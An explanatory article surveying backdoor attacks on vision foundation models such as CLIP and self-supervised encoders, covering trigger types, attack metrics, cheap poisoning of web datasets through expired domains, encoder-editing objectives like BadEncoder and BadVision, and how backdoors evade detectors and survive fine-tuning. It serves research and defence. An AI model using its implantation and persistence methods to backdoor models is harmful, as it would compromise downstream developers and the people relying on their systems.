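# Backdoor attacks on vision foundation models and the detection of triggered representations

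## Vision foundation models, backdoors and how they are measured

A vision model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary images but produces the output an attacker wants when an image contains a trigger, a mark the attacker chose in advance. Researchers have studied backdoor attacks on image classifiers since 2017. Most developers now build on a large pretrained model, often from a source they cannot check, instead of training their own from scratch. A backdoor in the pretrained model can pass into the systems they build.

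### Families of models

A vision foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad image data for reuse across many tasks. The reusable part is the encoder, which turns an image into a representation, or embedding. This is either a single vector or a grid of vectors with one for each region of the image. Training places the embeddings of images with similar content close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A developer who wants to classify road signs can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. If that classifier is a single linear layer, it is called a linear probe.

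The families differ mainly in what the encoder learns from. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moved each image closer to its own caption in a shared embedding space and further from other captions. Such a model can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training. To tell cats from dogs, for example, the user embeds the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one closer to the image. Self-supervised encoders learn without text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, by cropping and recolouring, and learns to give the copies similar embeddings and other images dissimilar ones. DINO trains one network to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image. Masked autoencoders hide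 much of an image and learn by reconstructing the missing parts.

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a click or a box as a prompt and returns a mask, the exact region that the object there covers. SAM2 extends this to video and keeps a memory of earlier frames. These models output no class label to change, so an attacker tries to make them return a wrong mask or no mask.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually reuse an existing image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses one from CLIP and MiniGPT-4 uses one called EVA, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) targets both chatbots through those encoders. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe CLIP, its close relative SigLIP and similar encoders as shared backbones whose vulnerabilities propagate to all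 downstream systems. "All" is a little strong, because whether a particular backdoor still works depends on what the downstream developer adds and retrains, and results vary between experiments.

### Inside a vision transformer

Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. A model with "/16" in its name uses patches 16 pixels wide, so an image at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 tokens. Many models add a class token (CLS), which corresponds to no patch. It gathers information about the whole image, and its final value often serves as the embedding.

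The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and attention is the step in each layer at which they exchange information. From every token the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights that one token hands out add up to 1, so whatever goes to one patch is lost to the rest. An attention map is a picture of these weights, most often those of the class token over the patches. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, and a map may show one head or an average.

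A layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. For a vector x, it computes x + Attention(x) and then adds the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because every contribution is added, they can measure how far a trigger shifts the stream at a given layer, subtract that shift and check whether the attacker's output disappears.

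Training measures a model's error with a single number, the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. If the cosine between the gradients from two batches of images is positive, a small training step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other; if it is negative, the step raises the loss on the other. One can also hold the model fixed and take the gradient with respect to an image's pixels, which shows how to alter the image to move the output in a chosen direction.

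### What separates a backdoor from an adversarial example

Adversarial examples are images that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that a model that nobody has tampered with gets them wrong. Attackers usually make them using pixel gradients, and they change only the input. Backdoor attacks, by contrast, are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that opened the field, makes a similar distinction. It describes adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker, who also chooses the trigger.

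Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make even a clean model misclassify many different images. A defender who finds a pattern that steers a suspect model therefore has not shown that anyone tampered with it. To show that, the defender also needs to compare the model with clean ones or know something about how it was trained.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data so that the model gets one particular image wrong. This attack, called targeted poisoning, needs no trigger and does not affect the model's output on other images. Some of the best-known evidence about poisoned web data concerns targeted poisoning, and that evidence does not automatically apply to backdoors.

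### Three classic triggers

The standard triggers date from 2017 to 2021 and were first used on classifiers that are small by today's standards. They are outdated as attacks, but experimenters still use them as test cases.

The BadNets trigger is a patch, a small, fixed pattern in one part of the image. Gu and colleagues trained a US road sign classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, an early indication that a backdoor can survive retraining for a new task.

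Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the Blended trigger, a pattern mixed faintly into the image. They attacked face recognition systems and assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the training data. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, exceeded 90% with about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000.

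*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly and smoothly instead of adding anything to it. They reasoned that people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. In their inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the images, against 2.6 to 7.7% for four older triggers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the attacker's class. Nguyen and Tran also trained the model to ignore random warps, so that only the chosen one would work. This required full control of training, whereas Chen and colleagues' much weaker attacker could only slip in samples.

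WaNet and Blended triggers are spread over the whole image, and many findings about patch triggers don't hold for them. Patch, WaNet and Blended triggers all transfer to foundation models. *CleanCLIP* (2023) implanted them in CLIP models by marking 1,500 of about 3 million training images and swapping their captions. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, covers later attacks that use natural objects such as glasses, or triggers that a generator tailors to each image. Some attacks are now designed specifically for encoders.

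### Measuring an attack and a detector

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Write f for the model, T(x) for image x with the trigger added, y for the true label and t for the attacker's target. Then, in Abbasi and colleagues' notation slightly simplified,

clean accuracy = Pr(f(x) = y), and attack success rate (ASR) = Pr(f(T(x)) = t).

Two more metrics describe a detector that screens images. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

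Suppose a model classifies 680 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 68%. The tester adds the trigger to all 1,000 images and the model assigns 990 of them to the attacker's class, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%. A detector then screens all 2,000 images and flags 950 of the triggered ones and 50 of the clean ones, which gives a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. But triggered images will be rare in use. If 10 images in 100,000 carry the trigger, the same detector catches nine or ten of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms.

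The first half of the example is realistic. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports an ASR of 99.61% at a clean accuracy of 68.04% for a BadNets trigger in a mid-sized CLIP model, and 98.30% at 67.84% for a Blended trigger. The clean accuracies mean little without the accuracy of the same model without the attack, because a drop between the two might arouse suspicion. A smaller problem with the ASR is that images already in the target class count as successes unless the tester excludes them.

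Many detectors give each input a score, and the tester must pick a threshold. A threshold that catches more triggered inputs also tends to flag more clean ones. Papers therefore often report AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have an unacceptable false positive rate at the threshold the tester needs.

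An encoder has no classes, so its ASR is measured on the encoder together with whatever sits on top. For example, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives CLIP a backdoor that targets captions containing the word "banana", then counts how many patched photographs CLIP labels as bananas in zero-shot use. The count may change with another classifier on the same encoder. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that an encoder's zero-shot classifier can be vulnerable when a linear probe on it is not, and they left the reason open. They also measured the backdoor's effect on the embeddings directly. Two unrelated natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 when both carried the trigger. For segmentation and detection, the ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the intended fault, such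 as a wrong mask, so it depends heavily on how wrong the mask must be to count.

### Routes for the attacker, and what the defender can see

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the defender can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | A few images, or image-caption pairs, in a huge public dataset | The trainer holds the data but cannot inspect it by hand; later users see only the model |
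| Tampered released model | The training process or the finished weights | The weights and some clean images of the defender's own, but no pretraining data |
| Compromised fine-tuning set | Part of the smaller dataset that adapts an encoder to a task | The whole set, and the model before and after |

Gu and colleagues described two ways a user might receive a backdoored model. The user either pays an outside party to train a network or downloads one from a public repository. In both cases the obvious check is accuracy on held-out images, which a backdoored model is built to pass. For present-day encoders, *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker runs the whole of pretraining and releases the resulting encoder. The defender knows nothing about the training pipeline or data but can compare the encoder with other public ones, such as CLIP and DINOv2.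 *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender only the suspect encoder and the one image to be tested. These assumptions affect how useful a detector's score is, because someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use a method that needs the pretraining data.

A defender faced with a poisoned fine-tuning set is much better off, provided the fine-tuning happened in-house. If a supplier did it, the defender is in the same position as with a tampered model. Attacks through fine-tuning data also tend to poison a larger share of it. The "banana" experiment poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3%, about thirty times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed in pretraining. Evidence on other routes, including changes to the architecture, is limited.

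### The cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset

Poisoning web data, if it works, is the route that requires the least from the attacker. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on the 3 million captioned images of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with triggers on only 300 of them (0.01%), and reached a 50% ASR in zero-shot classification. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) state in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an ASR of almost 100% is achievable at that poisoning rate.

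*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that an outsider could insert images into a real dataset for little money. Most large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used sets of image-text pairs, cost 60 US dollars a year. A thousand dollars bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for under a thousand dollars.

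To see whether people were still downloading these datasets, the team bought six domains for each of ten datasets, served only error messages from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had already done so. In CC3M, only one domain with more than ten images had changed both owners and pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was weaker because the original pictures no longer existed for comparison and the team examined only a sample of the domains with altered images.

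The price is well established, but it is an inference that an attacker could plant a backdoor this way. Someone who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. The attacker in Carlini and Terzis controlled both. To test the harder case, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, choosing images whose captions already suited the attack. The model misclassified the chosen image 60% of the time, and in a second test an image filter wrongly flagged the chosen image as unsafe over 90% of the time. Both tests used targeted poisoning without a trigger. Still, 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, so an attacker would have many captions to choose from, and a backdoor planted this way seems likely to work.

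It is also unclear how the amount of poison must grow with the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that attacks on language models depend on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset, which would make larger datasets easier to attack. Whether this also holds for image encoders has to be tested separately.

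As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of each file that the downloader checks against the list. Six of the ten datasets adopted it after the team's warning, while three that appeared later did not. The check also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed. Even by a looser measure than a hash, 175 million of LAION-400M's roughly 408 million images had changed by April 2022, so a hash check would have discarded over two-fifths of the data.

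LAION-5B, the larger successor of LAION-400M, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child abuse material in it, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts. Some datasets are still distributed as lists of image addresses rather than as images, including CommonPool, the follow-up to LAION-5B. In July 2026, *Theia* (2026) described rebuilding 100,000 images of a disaster-photograph dataset from its list of addresses, many of them dead. Its safeguards are aimed at broken downloads and error pages, not at valid pictures that someone has swapped in.

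### Why missing labels matter

Many defences against backdoors in classifiers start from the target class. Neural Cleanse, which Nguyen and Tran credit as the first method able to detect a backdoored model, searches for a patch for each label that would make the model assign images to that class. The patch has to be fairly large for an unaffected class, but a small one is enough for the attacker's class because the model already contains a shortcut to it. A label with an abnormally small patch is therefore suspicious.

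The search needs a list of labels and a score for each, but an encoder outputs only a vector of several hundred numbers or more. The attacker's target is a region of that vector space, which may not match any category the defender has thought of. A defender can train a classifier on the encoder's output and run the search on that, but the result then depends on which classes the defender chose. If the attacker targeted bananas and the defender's classifier sorts road signs, triggered images will land in the nearest sign class or be scattered over several. Some methods create pseudo-labels for the search. Chen and colleagues object that this applies only to a closed and finite set of labels, which a general-purpose encoder does not have.

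Poisoned training data is also harder to find by inspection. In a labelled dataset, a BadNets poison might be a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign, which a careful reader could catch. An unlabelled image has no label to check against. Captions help only partly, because web captions are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them.

The remaining option is to search the embedding space itself, as DECREE does. It looks for a trigger without reference to any class and assesses the encoder by how small a trigger it finds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* treats it as the only effective detector for its setting for these reasons. However, according to Huang and colleagues in the BackdoorIDS paper, DECREE requires images from the training set, which the user of a downloaded encoder seldom has.

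## Experiments that implant backdoors in image encoders

An image encoder outputs representations rather than labels, so a backdoor in one has to change the representations of triggered images. In the experiments below, researchers plant a backdoor, measure where triggered images fall in the embedding space, and test how systems built on the encoder behave. These experiments can show that an attack works for someone with the same access as the researchers, which ranges from a few hundred captioned images to full control of training. They can't be used to estimate how many published encoders contain backdoors, because the researchers planted all of these themselves.

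### The two-term objective

Write f₀ for the clean encoder, f for the backdoored copy, T(x) for image x with the trigger added, s for cosine similarity and v for the target, the representation the attacker wants triggered images to have. An attacker who can edit the weights starts from f = f₀ and trains f to lower

L = L_target + λ · L_clean, with

L_target = −(1/n) Σ s(f(T(x)), v) and L_clean = −(1/n) Σ s(f(x), f₀(x)),

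where both sums run over n ordinary images. The first term falls as triggered images move towards v, whatever they depict. The second falls as clean images stay where the clean encoder puts them, which preserves clean accuracy, and λ sets the balance. Neither term contains a label. An attacker who can only poison data doesn't get to choose the loss, but ordinary training has a similar effect: the poisoned examples pull, and the far more numerous clean examples hold everything else in place. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a paper from 2026, accordingly locates the damage in the geometry of the embedding space rather than in the output classes.

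The shift need not be large. CLIP multiplies each cosine by a constant, the logit scale, before it turns the results into probabilities. With a logit scale of 100, the odds of the target caption t against the true caption y are

exp(100 · (c_t − c_y)),

where c is the cosine between the image and the caption. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.17 with "a photo of a banana". The odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the dog. If the trigger changes the two cosines to 0.16 and 0.26, the odds are 22,000 to 1 in favour of the banana, although neither cosine has moved by more than 0.11. Even against 999 other captions that all trail by 0.10, the banana would keep about 96% of the probability.

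We can therefore infer little from a high ASR about where the encoder maps triggered images. Their representations may form a tight cluster, mix with those of clean images, or lie close to that of one chosen image, and a detector that looks for one of these arrangements can miss the others.

### A cluster built from false captions

The attacks from Carlini and Terzis to BadCLIP, which date from 2021 to 2024, are outdated, but researchers still use them as baselines. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older type of network than the vision transformer, and paired triggered photographs of all kinds with captions about the target class. Because CLIP also has a text encoder, training can bring a triggered image and its false caption together by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, but only moving the image's embedding puts a backdoor in the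 image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, reasoning that it is simpler for the model to move the images than to move every caption.

Triggered images clustered tightly, with a pairwise similarity of 0.78, five standard deviations above that of natural images. Carlini and Terzis used this gap to define the backdoor z-score, which is the average similarity of triggered pairs minus that of clean pairs, divided by the standard deviation among clean pairs. The z-score varies less between training runs than the attack success rate (ASR) does, and the two are related because images with similar embeddings are much more likely to get the same label. But the z-score can't replace the ASR. The poisoning rate that gave a similarity of 0.78 gave an ASR of only 50%, which suggests that triggered images can cluster tightly in a region where the target caption is not reliably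 the best match.

The number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least above some threshold. With 300 poisoned images, the z-score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million images. With 75, it held steady until the dataset reached about a million images, then fell. But 3 million images is less than a hundredth of a dataset such as LAION-400M, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

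Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million had z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The experiment did not test models as large as many current encoders, which have at least 300 million parameters.

### Editing a finished encoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) applies the two-term objective directly. The attacker either provides an encoder or downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it. The attack requires a set of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, such as a truck. The attacker does not see the downstream developer's data or influence how the developer trains a classifier.

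BadEncoder trains the backdoored encoder with a loss that has three terms. The first draws the representations of triggered images towards that of the truck picture. The truck picture's representation shifts as the weights change, so the second term anchors it where the clean encoder had put it. The third term, for clean images, hides the attack. Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time from an attack on a SimCLR encoder, using a downstream classifier for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The complete attack had an ASR of 99.73% and a clean accuracy of 76.18%, against 76.14% with the unaltered encoder. The ASR was 9.48% without the first term and 59.15% without the second. Without the third, clean accuracy fell to 50.08%, and the ASR fell to 9.09% because the classifier no longer recognised the truck picture itself.

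The choice of picture mattered just as much. Of three truck pictures, one gave an ASR of 99.73%, while the others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the downstream classifier misclassified those two. The backdoored encoder gives triggered images features similar to those of the chosen picture, so they get whatever label the classifier gives that picture. An attacker can reduce the risk of a misclassified picture by using several. With all three, the ASR was 99.24%.

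The attack also worked on larger encoders. On one that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the ASR was between 98.93% and 99.99% across three tasks. On CLIP in zero-shot use, it was 99.96% for STL-10, while clean accuracy fell from 94.60% to 92.80%. The 100% that Jia and colleagues report for CLIP on house numbers means little, because the clean encoder classified only 11.73% of those images correctly and already assigned 53.55% of the triggered ones to the target class. In all these tests the downstream system used the encoder unchanged, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive further training of the encoder.

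### Why contrastive training entangles the trigger with the target

Poisoning can also work without captions. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) added a patch to a small part of an unlabelled training set, and the trigger then produced many false positives for the target class. CTRL, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), replaces the patch with a distributed trigger, a faint pattern in the image's spatial frequencies. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests both CTRL and BadEncoder, and notes that the BadEncoder attacker must control training, whereas CTRL works through poisoned samples.

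Earlier research had found self-supervised encoders more robust to adversarial examples than supervised models, but the CTRL experiments found the two about equally vulnerable to backdoors. The paper suggests that both results arise because self-supervised encoders learn to give altered copies of an image the same representation. This training leads them to ignore many small changes, but it also leads them to rely on a trigger that survives the alterations, because the trigger stays the same across copies.

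The loss function makes this more precise. For two altered copies i and j of the same image, SimCLR minimises

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where z is the vector the network computes for a copy, τ is a constant and k runs over all the other copies in the batch. The numerator favours alignment, meaning that copies of the same image lie close together. The denominator favours uniformity, meaning that different images spread out. Other contrastive methods have different formulas but the same two tendencies, according to *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024).

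That paper also describes the attack used in the experiments by Saha and colleagues and in CTRL, where the attacker collects some images of the target class, such as trucks, and adds the trigger to them. Two copies of a marked image share both the truck and the trigger, so alignment strengthens both features. The trigger connects the marked images to one another, and the truck connects them to unmarked images of trucks. A photograph of a dog with the trigger shares only the trigger with the marked trucks, but that is enough to move its representation towards theirs, which lie among those of ordinary trucks.

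*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives this account and tests it by varying the strength of the trigger. The attack needs a trigger of intermediate strength. If the trigger is too weak, the content of the images dominates and the poisoned images are only loosely connected. If it is too strong, the encoder learns too little of their content, and the poisoned images separate from the target class. Because the encoder learns useful content from the poisoned images too, its loss on them falls about as fast as on clean ones, so a trainer can't easily use that speed to pick them out.

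This explanation assumes that the poisoned images belong to the target class and that the trigger survives cropping and recolouring often enough to appear in both copies. The first assumption doesn't hold for Carlini and Terzis, whose poisoned photographs could show anything. In their attack, false captions link the images to the target, and the trigger is the only thing the images reliably share. The explanation may therefore fit CTRL well but be incomplete for CLIP.

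### Alternatives to a tight cluster

A tight cluster of triggered representations can reveal an attack, because photographs of unrelated things do not normally have nearly identical representations. Drupe, which Tao, Wang and colleagues presented in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning*, belongs to a group of attacks that avoid such clusters. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* describes these attacks as scattering the triggered representations while keeping them within the target class's decision boundary. A classifier gives the same label anywhere inside that boundary, so the triggered images still receive the target label.

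Triggered images can then look like ordinary members of the target class if a defender examines only the representations. The representations still don't match the pictures, since an image of a dog has the representation of a truck. Hiding the cluster is also separate from hiding the trigger, because a trigger nobody can see may still produce a very tight cluster. *DSBA* (2026), a newer attack, cites Drupe along with several others whose titles call the attack or its trigger imperceptible, invisible or stealthy.

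BadCLIP, published in 2024, brings triggered images close to the target in both image and text space. It first optimises the trigger so that the clean CLIP model already places triggered images near the target captions and near real images of the target class. The poisoned training then has to change the model less. Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), reports results for both attacks under the same conditions. The experiments continued training OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. BadCLIP reached a zero-shot attack success rate of 98.81% on ImageNet. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 58.60%, compared with 59.69% for the clean model.

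Simple triggers did about as well on that test, with 97.00% for BadNets and 99.62% for Blended. When Liang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each encoder, BadNets fell to 0.19% and Blended to 0.01%, but BadCLIP still reached 76.00%. This may help explain why Carlini and Terzis found encoders whose zero-shot classifier was vulnerable when the linear probe was not. A zero-shot classifier compares images with captions, whereas a probe learns only from images. A trigger that moves an image towards the banana captions does not necessarily move it towards photographs of bananas, but BadCLIP's trigger is designed to do both.

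One result doesn't fit this explanation well. BadEncoder pulls triggered images towards a real picture, and Jia and colleagues obtained an ASR of at least 99.33% with classifiers trained on CLIP's features. But when Liang and colleagues compared attacks, they measured an ASR of 1.38% for BadEncoder with a probe on ImageNet. The tasks and settings differ, and researchers may tune a rival's attack less carefully than their own, so the low figure is weak evidence about BadEncoder.

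### Imitating one picture in detail

An attacker can fool a classifier by making a triggered image's features close to those of a target class, but a chatbot uses much more information from the encoder than the class. Its input is a set of hidden states that can contain more than 40,000 numbers, compared with about 512 for a typical embedding. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, by Liu and Zhang, introduces BadVision, an attack that tries to give every triggered image nearly the same detailed features as one target picture. The chatbot should then describe the target picture, including its colours and background, and answer questions about it.

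Liu and Zhang first tested whether data poisoning could bring the embeddings of triggered images close to that of a target picture. They implanted the Carlini and Terzis attack and BadCLIP in two CLIP encoders and measured the similarity for 4,000 triggered images. Average similarity rose by at most about 0.03, and by at most about 0.01 for BadCLIP. BadCLIP thus brings triggered images near the captions and the average of a class, but not near any particular member. Liu and Zhang give two reasons: the space that images share with captions drops much of the visual detail, and an attacker who only poisons data can't specify exactly where triggered images will be embedded.

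BadVision therefore edits the encoder using the two-term objective, with the clean encoder's features for the chosen picture as the fixed target. As in BadCLIP, the attacker first optimises the trigger on the clean encoder so that the weights need to change less. A third term trains the backdoored encoder to respond to other perturbations as the clean one would. Without it, the encoder becomes unusually sensitive to small perturbations, which detectors can exploit. The attacker needs a clean encoder and 5,000 ordinary images, but no knowledge of the chatbot.

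On the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, the average similarity between triggered images and the target picture rose from about 0.29 to 0.85, while clean images kept a similarity of about 0.95 to their original representations. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on all five test sets. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot's caption contained the main content of the target picture, for example a cat lying on a carpet. On EVA, the encoder inside MiniGPT-4, the similarity rose from about 0.50 to 0.76 and the ASR was 98 to 99%. Similarities on the two encoders are not directly comparable, since even unrelated images score about 0.50 on EVA.

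As a control, Liu and Zhang searched for a universal adversarial pattern against the clean encoders. On CLIP, the pattern raised the similarity to about 0.56 and the ASR to between 10 and 53%. On EVA, the ASR never exceeded 3%. An attacker could therefore achieve part of the effect on CLIP without modifying the model, but most of it comes from the backdoor.

The backdoor affected more than LLaVA's captions. Over eight benchmarks, triggered images caused an average relative error of 77.6%, while scores on clean images fell by only 1.4 points on average. On two question-answering benchmarks with triggered images, LLaVA correctly answered 54% of the yes-or-no questions, little better than guessing, and 14.73% of the open ones. The backdoor also transferred from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version without further training, with the same ASR of 100%. This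 is expected when both chatbots use the same encoder and leave it unchanged. Retraining the encoder along with the chatbot might weaken the backdoor, but these results don't show whether it would.

BadEncoder failed on CLIP in this comparison too, with an average ASR of 2.2%. The representations of clean images had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, so the attack had largely broken the encoder. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP lacks the capacity to learn this backdoor and keep its normal function, since the larger EVA did both. Another possible reason is that matching tens of thousands of numbers is much harder than the task Jia and colleagues set.

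### Gradient dilution and backdoors that survive fine-tuning

BadCLIP++ attributes the failure of attacks on image-text models to two causes. The first is cross-modal inconsistency. A poisoned pair usually has a caption that contradicts its image, such as a picture of a street described as a banana, and a filter can detect the mismatch. According to Liang and colleagues, the mismatch also drives training towards changes that serve only the trigger, which leave detectable traces in the weights and representations.

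The second diagnosis is "gradient dilution". If a share p of the training data is poisoned, the average gradient is roughly

g = (1 − p) · g_clean + p · g_trigger.

Liang and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the pairs, so the poisoned pairs have a weight of 0.003 in this average. When a user later fine-tunes the model on clean data, p is zero and every gradient is clean. On this account, these gradients pull triggered representations back towards where a clean model would place them.

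Older attacks do fade in this way. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data lowered the ASR of BadNets from 97.00% to 64.52% and that of WaNet from 98.37% to 32.45%. But fading alone doesn't identify the cause, because a backdoor would also disappear if clean gradients actively opposed it. The main experiments do not measure the relative size of the two gradients during training. (Researchers have measured the angle between them in BadVSFM, an attack on video segmentation models.)

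The experiment that comes closest to testing dilution uses the backdoor as a watermark, a hidden mark that lets owners recognise their model. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, CleanCLIP, a form of fine-tuning meant to remove backdoors, lowered the watermark's detection rate from 90.31% to 82.31%. With 1.0% poisoned, the detection rate barely changed, from 99.95% to 99.88%. These results fit the dilution account, although the backdoor was also weaker before fine-tuning when less data was poisoned.

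To reduce the inconsistency, BadCLIP++ keeps the original caption and works a phrase about the target into it. This makes the attack much weaker, and the other components are meant to restore its strength. Two shape the trigger so that triggered images form a compact cluster centred near the average of real banana images. A third selects captions that already suit the target. The last two require control of training. One aligns poisoned images with their captions, and the other penalises changes to weights that matter for normal use. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, and the figures are ASRs on ImageNet in per cent.

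| Version | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |
| Target phrase inside the original caption | 63.22 | 51.37 | 23.95 |
| Cluster centre near the target class | 84.30 | 81.83 | 55.08 |
| More compact cluster | 91.82 | 89.61 | 66.23 |
| Selected captions | 98.92 | 93.41 | 81.13 |
| Alignment during training | 99.99 | 97.34 | 99.98 |
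| Penalty on weight changes | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

The backdoor is strikingly persistent in the last two rows, but an attacker who can only poison data can achieve only the results up to the row for selected captions. The figure there after CleanCLIP is 81.13%, lower than the original BadCLIP's 89.60%, so this attacker's gain is captions that look less suspicious. The claimed persistence most benefits an attacker who trains and publishes the whole model.

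Liang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the backdoor persists. Let m be the distance between the average representation of the target class and that of other images, and let ε be an upper limit on the distance between the centre of the triggered cluster and the target class. They prove that if

m > κ · ε,

the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss do not oppose each other, meaning that their inner product is at least zero. Here κ measures how unevenly changes to the weights translate into changes in the representation. If triggered images lie close enough to real bananas, training the model to recognise bananas better should also help the backdoor. A second result bounds how much one clean training step of size η can change the backdoor loss:

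ΔL_backdoor ≤ −η · ‖g_b‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos θ + ½ · K · η² · ‖g_c‖²,

where g_b and g_c are the backdoor and clean gradients, θ is the angle between them and K limits the curvature of the loss. If cos θ is positive and the step is small enough, the backdoor loss cannot rise.

The theory assumes smooth encoders, small steps and a model that stays in a region where poisoned images and captions are already well aligned. The condition on m is demanding if κ is large. With κ = 100, the cluster would have to be over a hundred times closer to the target class than that class is to other images. The first result permits cos θ = 0, and the bound then allows the backdoor loss to rise slightly at every step. The proof that the cluster contracts lets each representation move freely, but a real attacker can change only the one trigger that all the images share. The bound also covers only the loss after a single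 step, not the ASR after thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues report supporting checks of compactness, gradient direction and curvature, so the theory may well describe their model, but it does not guarantee that such a backdoor survives fine-tuning in general.

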